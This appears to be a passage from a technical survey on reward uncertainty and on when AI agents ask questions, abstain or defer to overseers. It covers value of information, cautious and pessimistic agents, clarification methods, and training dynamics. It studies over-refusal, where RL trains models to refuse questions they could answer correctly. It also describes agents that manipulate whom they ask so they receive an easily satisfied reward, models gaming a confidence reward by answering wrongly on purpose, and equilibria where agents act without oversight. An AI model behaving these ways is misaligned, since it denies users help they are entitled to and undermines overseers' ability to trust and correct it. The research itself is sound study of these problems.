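| Fixed penalised scores (λ = 0.5) | B | 1.99 | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance of the whole plan | B | 1.99 | 1.18 |
| Worst of the five models | B | 1.8 | 0 |

For a risk-neutral agent, the value of information has an advantage over the variance because it does not depend on the models' zero points. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt raises both terms of the formula equally, so the shifted scores that made A look perfectly certain still give 3.56 − 3 = 0.56. The payoff for abstaining does need a common scale, because v = 2 means nothing until developers relate it to the reward models' scores. They can do this by including a refusal among the responses that people compare, so that every reward model scores it too. They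 must also relate the penalty for asking a question to those scores.

The option to abstain also changes the value of asking a question. At v = 2.5, a mean-maximising agent that learned Model 5 is right would abstain instead of choosing B, which raises the value of the answer to 0.70. The value peaks at 0.80 when v = 3, where the agent is indifferent between A and abstaining. It falls to zero at v = 4, because no answer would make acting better than abstaining.

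### Useful questions and informative ones

A person can answer a question about whatever leads Model 5 to give A a low score, such as whether an informal tone would be unwelcome, even though they can't say which reward model is right. A yes-or-no answer that separates Model 5 from the other models is worth the full 0.56.

Many systems instead choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty, measured in bits. A question that separates Model 5 from the others yields 0.72 bits, and one that separates Models 1 and 2 from the other three yields 0.97 bits, so a system that maximises information gain would ask the second. But the answer would not change the system's choice here, because A has the higher mean reward either way.

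Looking only one question ahead causes a different mistake. A question that separates Models 3 and 4 from the rest is also worth nothing alone, but combined with the earlier question it can isolate Model 5, so the pair is worth 0.56. If each question reduces the reward by 0.2, asking both is better than acting immediately, but an agent that values them one at a time would ask neither.

### Learning to abstain from disagreement

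Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether an agent could discover a safe action without anyone labelling it as safe. The agent sees an image and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten correspond to the digits 0 to 9 and give a reward of 1 if they match the digit in the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always gives a reward of 0.25. The researchers call this action asking for help, but it amounts to abstaining because it reveals nothing about the image.

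In one experiment, an agent had ten actions, one for each digit, and an eleventh that earned the same reward for every training image. Researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards from 60,000 images of handwritten digits, varying the starting weights and the order of examples. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. For a picture of a boot, the networks disagreed about the rewards for the digit actions but agreed about the eleventh, because its reward had never varied in training.

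The k-of-N algorithm used this disagreement to train a policy. In each of 100 rounds, it drew N networks, computed the current policy's value under each, and improved the policy under the k networks that gave it the lowest values. With k = N, the policy maximises the average value. With k = 1 and N = 20, it nearly maximises the worst-case value. For large N, the objective approaches CVaR over the worst k/N of the networks.

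| Images | Help rate, each image optimised separately (1-of-20) | Help rate, one policy for all images (1-of-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | 2% | Almost 0% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |

A policy that relied on a single network chose the help option for only about 2 percent of the clothing and 1 percent of the letters. When the cautious policy guessed a digit for a letter, it was usually a letter that looks like a digit, such as o, s or l.

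The help rate for clothing fell from 89 to 29 percent when the researchers pooled the risk over all images. Pooling uses one worst network, the one that gives the policy the lowest average reward over the whole set. A network that predicts a low reward for a guess on one boot may predict a high reward for a guess on a shirt, so much of the disagreement cancels. When the algorithm treats each image separately, it can use the worst network for that image.

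The running example shows the same effect. Suppose five prompts each offer the choice between A and B, and the scores shift by one model from prompt to prompt, so that a different model gives A its lowest score each time. If a worst-case agent evaluates each prompt separately, the worst case is −1 for A and 1.8 for B, so it chooses B every time. If it pools the prompts, every model gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 2, so it chooses A every time. Pooling makes sense if only the total matters. If each prompt comes from a different user, a good answer for one does not compensate another for a bad answer, so the separate calculation is more appropriate.

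In a harder version, asking for help earned a small reward when a signal showed that help was available and was the worst action otherwise. The cautious policies never asked for help when it was unavailable. However, caution lowered accuracy on familiar digits. With help available and each image optimised separately, the most cautious policy labelled 84 percent of digits correctly and asked for help on 10 percent, while a policy that maximised average reward labelled 99 percent correctly.

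Mohammedalamen and colleagues also found that caution requires good knowledge of the safe option. When they added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 percent of the digits, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help on unfamiliar images. The networks had too little data to learn that asking for help gave a consistent reward. With 10 percent of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. The help rates on clothing measure caution, not accuracy, because clothing images have no correct digit and the researchers defined no true reward for them.

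### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Abstaining never resolved the agent's doubts in those experiments. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can instead let a mentor, such as a person, choose its next action. The agent keeps a probability distribution over world-models, which predict both observations and rewards. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

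A worst-case agent may see no value in asking, as the table of decision rules showed, so Cohen and Hutter add a separate rule for when to defer to a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

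With probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof considers a variant of the true world in which E makes every later reward zero:

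1. Until E happens, the variant and the true world make identical predictions, so no evidence can lower the variant's probability relative to the true world's.
2. If β is high enough, the variant stays among the models that the agent considers.
3. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers.

The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's lifetime is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the variant. If w is 0.001, then β = 0.99999 guarantees a probability of at least 99 percent, but β = 0.95 gives no guarantee.

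The theorem does not restrict the mentor, so the mentor must be someone who would not cause the catastrophe, E. If the mentor causes E once, the agent is free to repeat it. The theorem applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones, so a very pessimistic agent will also avoid helpful things that nobody has done before. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers. Their results about performance and deferring give no time bounds, and the agent requires too much computation to run except with very simple models.

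### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and does not use a distribution over world-models. Each action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs, and when it asks, it learns only which action the mentor would take. The goal is for the agent to become as safe as the mentor over a long period while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

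They first prove that this is impossible in general, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The possible situations might form a line divided into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks will never have asked about most of the sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are so many guesses that catastrophe becomes almost certain.

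The guarantee therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that ordinary learning methods can learn. It also assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's action from a nearby situation reduces safety by at most a constant times the distance between the two. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action and takes it if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Good predictions make mistakes rare, and any that remain are small because the algorithm asks in unfamiliar situations.

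In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to tasks where an action can permanently change what is possible later. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad state is penalised for every later step. The agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

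The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions, so the bound would allow a question at nearly every step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from existing data. They also note that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build.

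The mentor in these results may be imperfect, but the agent becomes only about as good as the mentor. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the agent acts.

With this approach, an agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, regardless of the stakes. It would ask about an unfamiliar choice between two harmless responses, where the value of information is close to zero. On the other hand, it can ask when every reward model agrees and a value-of-information agent would act.

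### Clarifying questions in language-model assistants

*Rational Clarification* presents a working version of the value-of-information rule, called REVOIR. It needs no training, unlike policies that learn when to ask by gradient descent. For an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five interpretations of the request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
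2. It proposes five clarifying questions and simulates the user's reply to each question under each interpretation.
3. For each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts an answer and scores the answer against the interpretations.
4. It asks the best question if the expected score, less the cost of the messages, is higher than the value of answering now.

Messages carry no penalty up to a word budget, after which the penalty rises to 1 at twice the budget. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of answering immediately includes what the assistant would learn from the correction, so answering can serve the same purpose as asking.

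The researchers used simulated users to test the method on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The table shows selected results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in conversations that ended with the assistant's answer.

| Method | Questions asked | Answer correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary reasoning prompt | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, moderate word budget | 3.95 | 0.544 |
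| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Best of 20 samples from the reasoning prompt | 5.63 | 0.564 |

REVOIR did better than information gain with fewer questions, as the theory predicts. But it led an ordinary prompt with about the same number of questions by only 0.003, and drawing 20 samples did slightly better but used more computation. REVOIR's advantage was clearer with larger models. With GPT-5.4-mini, the ordinary prompt led to few questions and less accurate answers, and giving the model more time to reason did not make it ask more. Methods based on uncertainty alone were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

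When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method tested on the small model that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. It used two to four per conversation, while a rule that asked questions until uncertainty fell below a threshold used as many as twelve.

A second test, ADAPT, involved planning household tasks such as cooking breakfast for a user with unstated preferences. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched that assistant, though it asked one-eleventh as many questions, so the examples accounted for part of its success.

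Language models played the users in both tests. On CondAmbigQA, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic quality scores in 41 of 57. The assistant's own model of the user differed from the simulator, but real people may be less predictable than either. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

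These tests score the final answer, so they do not directly show whether each question was worth asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark, Ask2Decide, that measures this by turning each decision into an optimisation problem. A simulated colleague holds facts missing from the records, and a solver computes which of them matter to the plan.

### Wrong answers and misjudged costs

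The figure of 0.56 assumes that people always answer correctly. Suppose instead that a person answers the yes-or-no question about Model 5 correctly with probability q. A correct warning, which has probability 0.2q, gains 2.8 by moving the agent from A to B. A false warning, which has probability 0.8(1 − q), loses 1.95, because B is worth 2.05 on average when A is worth 4. If the agent follows the answer, the value of asking is

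0.56q − 1.56(1 − q).

This is 0.35 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.14 at 80 percent. Between 50 and about 74 percent, the agent should choose A whatever the person says, so asking has no value. An agent that wrongly assumes every answer is correct still expects to gain 0.56 from asking. At 70 percent accuracy, following the answers would reduce its expected reward by 0.08, in addition to the penalty for asking. Repeating the question helps only if the errors are independent, and someone who has misunderstood it will probably give the same wrong answer again.

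The time and money needed to get an answer matter as much as accuracy. An agent that ignores the user's time will ask about trivial doubts, while one that overestimates the burden of a question will guess. Considering only one prompt can also undervalue an answer that applies to many. If one answer settles the same doubt across 1,000 prompts, it is worth up to 560, which may justify consulting even an expensive expert.

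### Questions that influence the answer

An agent can also choose whom to ask, or how to phrase a question, to get the answer it can most easily satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent's answer determines which career is rewarded, with 10 for succeeding as a banker or 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child maximises reward by asking the mother, even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

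In a small grid world, the same setup led agents not to ask. Both parents would have answered "doctor", and the agent had this information. But as long as it asked neither parent, the learning rule gave each career a probability of one half. The agent went straight for the banker's money, a plan with a computed value of 4.9. Under the doctor reward, which both parents would have chosen, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

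The mistake is to let the answer determine the reward instead of treating it as evidence about a reward that is already fixed. In the running example, suppose a leading question always gets the reply that A is fine. An agent that lets the reply determine the reward values the question at 4 − 3 = 1, more than the honest question's 0.56. An agent that knows the person would give this reply whatever they wanted learns nothing from it, and so values the question at zero.

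Armstrong and colleagues derive a test for this problem, which an agent passes if the average reward function it expects to learn is the same whatever it does. Passing is necessary but not sufficient to avoid the problem. They imagine a chess player whose goal, a win for White or a win for Black, depends on a coin flip, and who can swap the two goals before the flip. The average goal stays the same, but after a swap the player only has to lose, which is much easier than winning. A stronger condition is that the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Developers can meet it by defining the reward as what the person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, or had never been switched on. They have to define that counterfactual in advance, and the agent has to estimate it.

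### A true reward outside the hypotheses

The calculation considers only the reward functions the agent thinks possible. If all five models gave A a score of 3 and missed the same invented citation in it, the calculated value of asking would be zero, however harmful the citation was. A shared error can also make a question look too valuable. Suppose all five models overrate B by 1.5 points. After learning that Model 5 is the closest to the truth, the agent would choose B and earn 0.3 instead of the expected 1.8. The answer would be worth only 0.26, less than the 0.4 penalty for asking.

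This limitation affects open questions most. Asking "Is anything wrong with this answer?" might reveal the citation, but a simulated user built from the five models would never mention it, so the agent estimates no benefit from asking. The unfamiliarity rule of Plaut and colleagues could still prompt a question if its distance measure detected something unusual about the response.

Developers can assign some probability to none of the models being right. If that probability is 0.1, and A would then be worth −10 and B 0, the mean reward falls to 1.7 for A and 1.8 for B, so the agent chooses B. If A would be worth −8 instead, its mean is 1.9 and the agent chooses A. The comparison data do not determine these numbers, so developers have to set them by judging how bad an unforeseen error could be.

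## Training a policy to ask or abstain

An agent that calculates expected values abstains or asks whenever the payoffs make that worthwhile. Language models usually have to learn this behaviour through reinforcement learning, which changes their weights in small steps and can lead to very different behaviour. For example, under one widely recommended set of payoffs, training can make a model refuse questions it would answer correctly 95 percent of the time.

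The payoffs are 1 for a correct answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer is right with probability q, answering is worth

m = q − w(1 − q) = (1 + w)q − w

on average. A rational agent therefore answers when q exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 0.5 at w = 1 and 0.82 at w = 4.5.

### How the reward gradient and the KL penalty fade together

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study what gradient training does with these payoffs. Let p be the policy's probability of answering a question, and let ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds, which training adjusts. The reference policy's log-odds are ℓ₀. Changing ℓ slightly changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the expected reward p·m has slope p(1 − p)·m. The KL penalty on the choice between answering and abstaining has slope p(1 − p)(ℓ − ℓ₀). The total push on ℓ is therefore

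p(1 − p) · [m − β(ℓ − ℓ₀)].

The KL penalty has little effect on the policy when p is close to zero. Developers rely on it to pull harder as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and the term in brackets does grow, but the factor in front of it shrinks much faster. For a question with q = 0.95 and w = 4.5, answering is worth 0.725. The reward then pushes ℓ up by 0.18 when p is 0.5, but by only 0.0007 when p is 0.001. If β is 0.01 and the reference policy answers 88 percent of the time, the KL penalty adds less than 0.0001 when p is 0.001.

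A weak push in the right direction would still get there eventually. If every question had its own adjustable ℓ, each would settle at ℓ₀ + m/β, which is on the correct side of the threshold for nearly all questions when β is small. Che and colleagues show that collapse requires three conditions:

1. Answering every question loses reward on average.
2. The questions share the parameters that set ℓ, and a question's own features can shift its ℓ by only a limited amount.
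3. Abstaining is an action that the policy samples during training.

Suppose 80 percent of the training questions have q = 0.25 and the rest have q = 0.95. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Most updates to the shared parameters therefore lower the probability of answering, even on easy questions. Once the policy rarely answers anything, the net update raises that probability only if the policy is at least about 17 times as likely to answer an easy question as a hard one. It has to learn this distinction from gradients that shrink as it answers less often, so recovery is possible but can take extremely long.

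The average reward rises throughout the collapse. In this example, answering everything earns −2.36 per question, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns 0.145. The reward curve climbs by 2.36 as the policy goes from answering everything to refusing everything, and the missing 0.145 is hard to notice. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, so the curve looks like ordinary training levelling off. The loss follows this pattern because the update to the shared parameters is proportional to the loss, and the loss falls in proportion to both that update and its own size, so it falls at a rate proportional to the square of the loss.

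The KL penalty also does little to discourage total refusal. If the reference policy answers 88 percent of the time, refusing everything gives a divergence of log(1/0.12), or 2.1, which lowers the objective by only 0.02 at β = 0.01. Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref ‖ π) would help, because it grows without limit as the probability of answering, p, approaches zero. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, wouldn't solve the problem, because its gradient shrinks along with those of the other terms.

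### How group normalisation changes the threshold

GRPO introduces a separate error by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group of G sampled responses. When answers are rare, a group typically contains at most one answer with reward r and G − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1).

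With eight responses, a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether w is 1, 4.5 or 100. The average push is proportional to q − (1 − q), which changes sign at q = 0.5. At w = 4.5, GRPO therefore encourages rare answers to questions with q between 0.50 and 0.82, where abstaining has the higher expected payoff. When answers to those questions are common, it correctly discourages them. The two effects balance at an answer rate of around 1/G, so the group size G determines how often the policy answers these questions.

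Some training methods discard groups whose rewards are all the same and draw new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the expected push per sampled response. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves w but does not prevent the collapse.

### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on short factual questions at w = 4.5. For 80 percent of the training questions, the model answered correctly 15 to 35 percent of the time, and for the other 20 percent, it did so at least 90 percent of the time. The model's first token had to mark either an answer or a refusal, which let the researchers read p exactly. They did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so this division could not have caused a collapse.

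In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94 to 97 percent of these questions right.

A control run removed the reward updates from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median stayed at 1.000, so the reward updates from hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. After that collapse, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient had a norm of 108.

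A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also recovered. This model was already fairly cautious, answering only 51 percent of the questions it could answer when offered the option to abstain. It collapsed by step 10 and stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, so a developer who stopped after a few thousand would have seen no sign of recovery. By step 7,943 the median had returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65.

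The researchers built the question mixture to meet the first condition, so these runs don't show how often ordinary training data would meet it. They also used only one model family and a fixed refusal token. A model that can refuse in its own words might behave differently.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

The proposed repair removes the abstain action from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

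αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

The average slope in c is 2(q − c), which pushes the reported confidence c towards the true probability q. This slope does not shrink merely because answers become rare. At deployment, the system shows an answer only if c exceeds w/(1 + w), so developers can change w without retraining the model.

The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that honestly reports its confidence q scores 1 − q + q² on average. This average is 0.79 at q = 0.3 and 1 at q = 0, so the model could raise its score by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

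In simulations with w = 4.5 and a strong signal of difficulty, the ideal policy answered 47 percent of questions, a policy trained to report its confidence answered 44 percent, and a policy trained to abstain answered none. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter language model with α = 2 raised the share of questions above the confidence threshold from 47 to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98 percent of questions above the threshold and 94 percent accuracy. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small extra layer and did not test confidence stated in words.

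*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the decision to abstain outside the language model's training. A small network reads the model's internal state as the model writes and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. The system stops writing when that estimate falls below a chosen reward for abstaining. Qwen2.5 solved 43 percent of OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems. When the system abstained on 90 percent of the problems, 91 percent of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75 percent for the best alternative method. The language model's weights stay fixed, so training the estimator cannot make the model itself stop answering.

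### Reported successes with three-valued rewards

Other researchers have used the same kind of payoffs to train models that abstain on some questions and still answer others. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with w = 1. During training, abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts this method by adding 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of abstaining, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. If one of four attempts is correct, abstaining gets an extra 0.5. In one training run of 20 steps, the change improved the balance between missed and needless abstentions on only 17 of 31 test datasets and left accuracy almost unchanged. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 instead of 1 made both the balance and accuracy collapse.

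In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that models trained with the same payoffs as *TruthRL* often moved towards abstaining on every question early in training. Most of the groups of responses that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in such groups. Their method, KARL, therefore penalises abstaining when any response in the group is correct and rewards it otherwise. In its first stage, wrong answers and abstentions get the same reward on much of the data, so that the model can learn to answer.

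The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The last two columns apply the payoffs to 100 questions.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 | −210 |
| No reward for abstaining | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 13 | −140 |
| Three-valued reward, as in *TruthRL* | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23 | −17 |
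| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26 | −32 |

KARL's extra correct answers outweigh its extra errors only if w, the penalty for an error, is below 1.5. This follows from its reward, which favors answering if even one response in a group is correct. When each response has a q = 0.1 chance of being correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct response 57 percent of the time. At w = 4.5, refusing every question would score higher than all four methods, though none of them was trained for that penalty.

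Che and colleagues reconcile their result with *TruthRL* and *TIAR* in three ways. Both methods use w = 1, where group normalisation leaves the threshold at 0.5. Their training data may have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose reward, particularly when the model could look up documents. And a rising average reward is not evidence against a collapse. The KARL experiments fit this explanation. Before training, Llama got about 41 percent of its attempted answers right and Qwen2.5-7B about 34 percent, so answering everything would probably have lost reward at w = 1. After training with the three-valued reward, Llama abstained on 54 percent of questions and Qwen on 83 percent.

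### From doubt about facts to doubt about preferences

In all these experiments, the model is unsure which answer is factually correct, but the reward for a correct answer is known. With reward uncertainty, the agent may know exactly what a response contains and still not know whether the person wants it.

The argument about fading gradients does transfer, because it depends only on the payoffs and on how the policy samples its actions. If acting is worse than abstaining on most training prompts, a policy can learn to abstain even on prompts where people's wishes are clear. It can likewise stop asking questions if most of those it samples early in training are not worth asking.

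Group normalisation affects this training too, and can push the policy to answer when it should abstain. Suppose abstaining earns 0, and each training reward for response A comes from one of the five models in the running example, chosen at random. If Model 5 scored A at −100 instead of −1, the mean reward for A would be −16.8 and the agent should abstain. But when A is the only response in a group that is not an abstention, GRPO keeps only the sign of its reward. That sign is positive 80 percent of the time, so training pushes the policy towards A.

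The repair is harder to transfer to preferences because it requires knowing whether each answer was correct. People would have to judge whether each response was what they wanted. If a reward model supplied those judgments instead, the reported confidence would predict the reward model's judgment, including any errors left by its training.

### Rewarding questions about what the user wants

Researchers can train questions about intent more directly when they know the user's true goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. The reward for a question is

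[log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L,

where L is the length of the goal in tokens. It measures how much the reply raises the probability that the model gives to the true goal. Not asking earns zero. The simulated user reveals information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because a more helpful one would let the model earn rewards with vague questions.

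They tested it on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, the share of tasks completed rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. With one agent, training the questioner cut its questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The test covered only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the gain for a single agent is often just one to three extra tasks.

Deng and colleagues also trained an agent without the second term in the reward, and its success rate was 12.8 percent, compared with 17.8 percent with the term. The cause is unclear, because the second term is the same for every question sampled at a given point in a conversation and so should cancel when training compares those questions. Either the version without the term scored silence differently, or training runs vary enough to produce a gap of this size.

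This reward measures information and not the value of a question, and it has no term for the user's time.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that rewards the decision to ask separately from the question's content. It adds 0.3 for asking about a request that annotators labelled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. A second reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The paper reports how a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way behaved on questions about financial tables.

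| Training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Without the reward for content | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

Only about 16 percent of the requests in this dataset were ambiguous, so even the full method would ask roughly three unnecessary questions for every two useful ones. Replacing the frozen copy with the model being trained lowered the answer score to 0.607. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a scoring standard that shifts as the model changes.

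Both methods rely on simulated users who know exactly what they want. CIGAsk also needs the ambiguity labels, and its bonus is the same whether a misunderstanding would be trivial or disastrous. A policy trained this way learns which requests resemble those that annotators found ambiguous. Its reward does not depend on how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

### Deference learned from the payoffs

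In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it is unsure what the person wants. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, show that a policy can learn to defer without representing that uncertainty. A fixed policy proposes each action. A second policy decides whether to go ahead or ask, and at the same time a person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. The second policy and the person receive the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

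Their main theorem covers games in which one shared function tracks how each player's own choices change that player's value. It also assumes that being asked more often does not in itself benefit the person beyond what the shared function captures. Under these assumptions, if the agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot harm the person. This is true by definition when the agent and the person have identical rewards, and the harder task is to write a reward that captures what the person cares about.

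In a grid world, the penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the harm and has no later effects, the two policies should use it whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.4 percent. The policies learned to avoid lava completely and intervened on about 28 percent of steps.

A second test used 144 tasks with tools such as email and smart locks. Separately trained language models, each with 30 billion parameters, played the agent and the person. On average, the agent asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. Two models can therefore learn to coordinate, but real people may be slower, less consistent or less willing to oversee the agent.

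Learning can also settle on a bad outcome. If the person always trusts the agent, asking lowers the reward and changes nothing, and overseeing is equally pointless if the agent never asks. Neither side gains by changing alone, so acting without oversight is stable even in dangerous situations. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe stable outcome exists when safe policies exist, but they don't prove that training will always find it.

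The agent learns to ask where its training penalised acting. If the developers' list of unsafe actions omits a harm, training gives the agent no incentive to ask about it, even if a reward model's uncertainty would be high. A high rate of asking in risky situations is therefore not evidence that the policy responds to uncertainty.

### Warning signs during training

Before training, developers can check for the main condition that leads a policy to collapse into always abstaining. They can make the reference policy answer every training prompt and compare its average reward with the payoff for abstaining. If the average is lower, they can add easier prompts, delay the reward for abstaining, or train the policy to report its confidence instead.

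The average reward should not be the main measure during training, because it typically rises towards the payoff for abstaining as the policy collapses and its answer rate falls. Another sign of collapse is a growing share of groups that contain only abstentions, which give no reward gradient. With eight responses per group and an answer probability of 0.001, 99.2 percent of groups contain only abstentions.

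The most informative check uses a fixed set of prompts that the reference policy handles reliably. At intervals during training, developers can record how often the policy answers these prompts rather than abstaining, and how accurate it is when forced to answer. If it rarely answers but is still accurate when forced to, training has suppressed the answers, whereas a fall in both measures means the model has lost the ability. Small gradient norms alone don't show that training has failed, since they also occur when it has succeeded.

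With GRPO, developers can also run short trials at two values of w. If the policy answers the same questions in both trials, normalisation has probably removed the penalty.

Developers should record separately how often the policy asks users about clear requests and about ambiguous ones, because a single average can hide a policy that asks about everything or about the wrong things. They should also read a sample of the exchanges. Without the reward for when to ask, the CIGAsk model's questions failed about twice as often, commonly because it answered its own question without waiting for the user or restated the request instead of asking anything. If people approve nearly every request for oversight without looking, the agent gains nothing by asking, and further training will teach it to stop asking.

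## What the weights retain when the reward model is removed

Developers normally deploy a language model without the reward models that helped train it, so anything the policy learned from their disagreement must be stored in its weights. A policy trained to ask questions or abstain can express doubt by doing so. Training on a reward penalised for uncertainty only shifts probability between ordinary responses, and those probabilities carry little information about reward uncertainty.

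### How bad and uncertain responses become indistinguishable

In Hahami and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r̃/β), the reward enters only as r̃, a single number for each response. In the running example, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, subtracting half the variance gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 1.99, which lowers the probability of A from 0.73 to 0.27.

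If A were replaced by a response that all five models score at exactly 1, the optimal policy would still choose the replacement with probability 0.27. The same is true of a response whose scores have a mean of 5 and a variance of 8. The policy therefore doesn't distinguish a response that is certainly mediocre from one that is probably excellent but possibly terrible.

Some of the reward information survives. Rearranging the formula shows that β · log(π/π_ref) equals the penalised score plus a constant for the prompt, so anyone with both sets of weights can recover the gap of −0.99 between A and B. But they can't work out from one policy's probabilities that this gap combines A's advantage of 1 in mean reward with its disadvantage of 1.99 from the variance penalty. A second policy trained with λ = 0 would let them separate the two, because its gap would be +1, the difference in mean reward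 alone.

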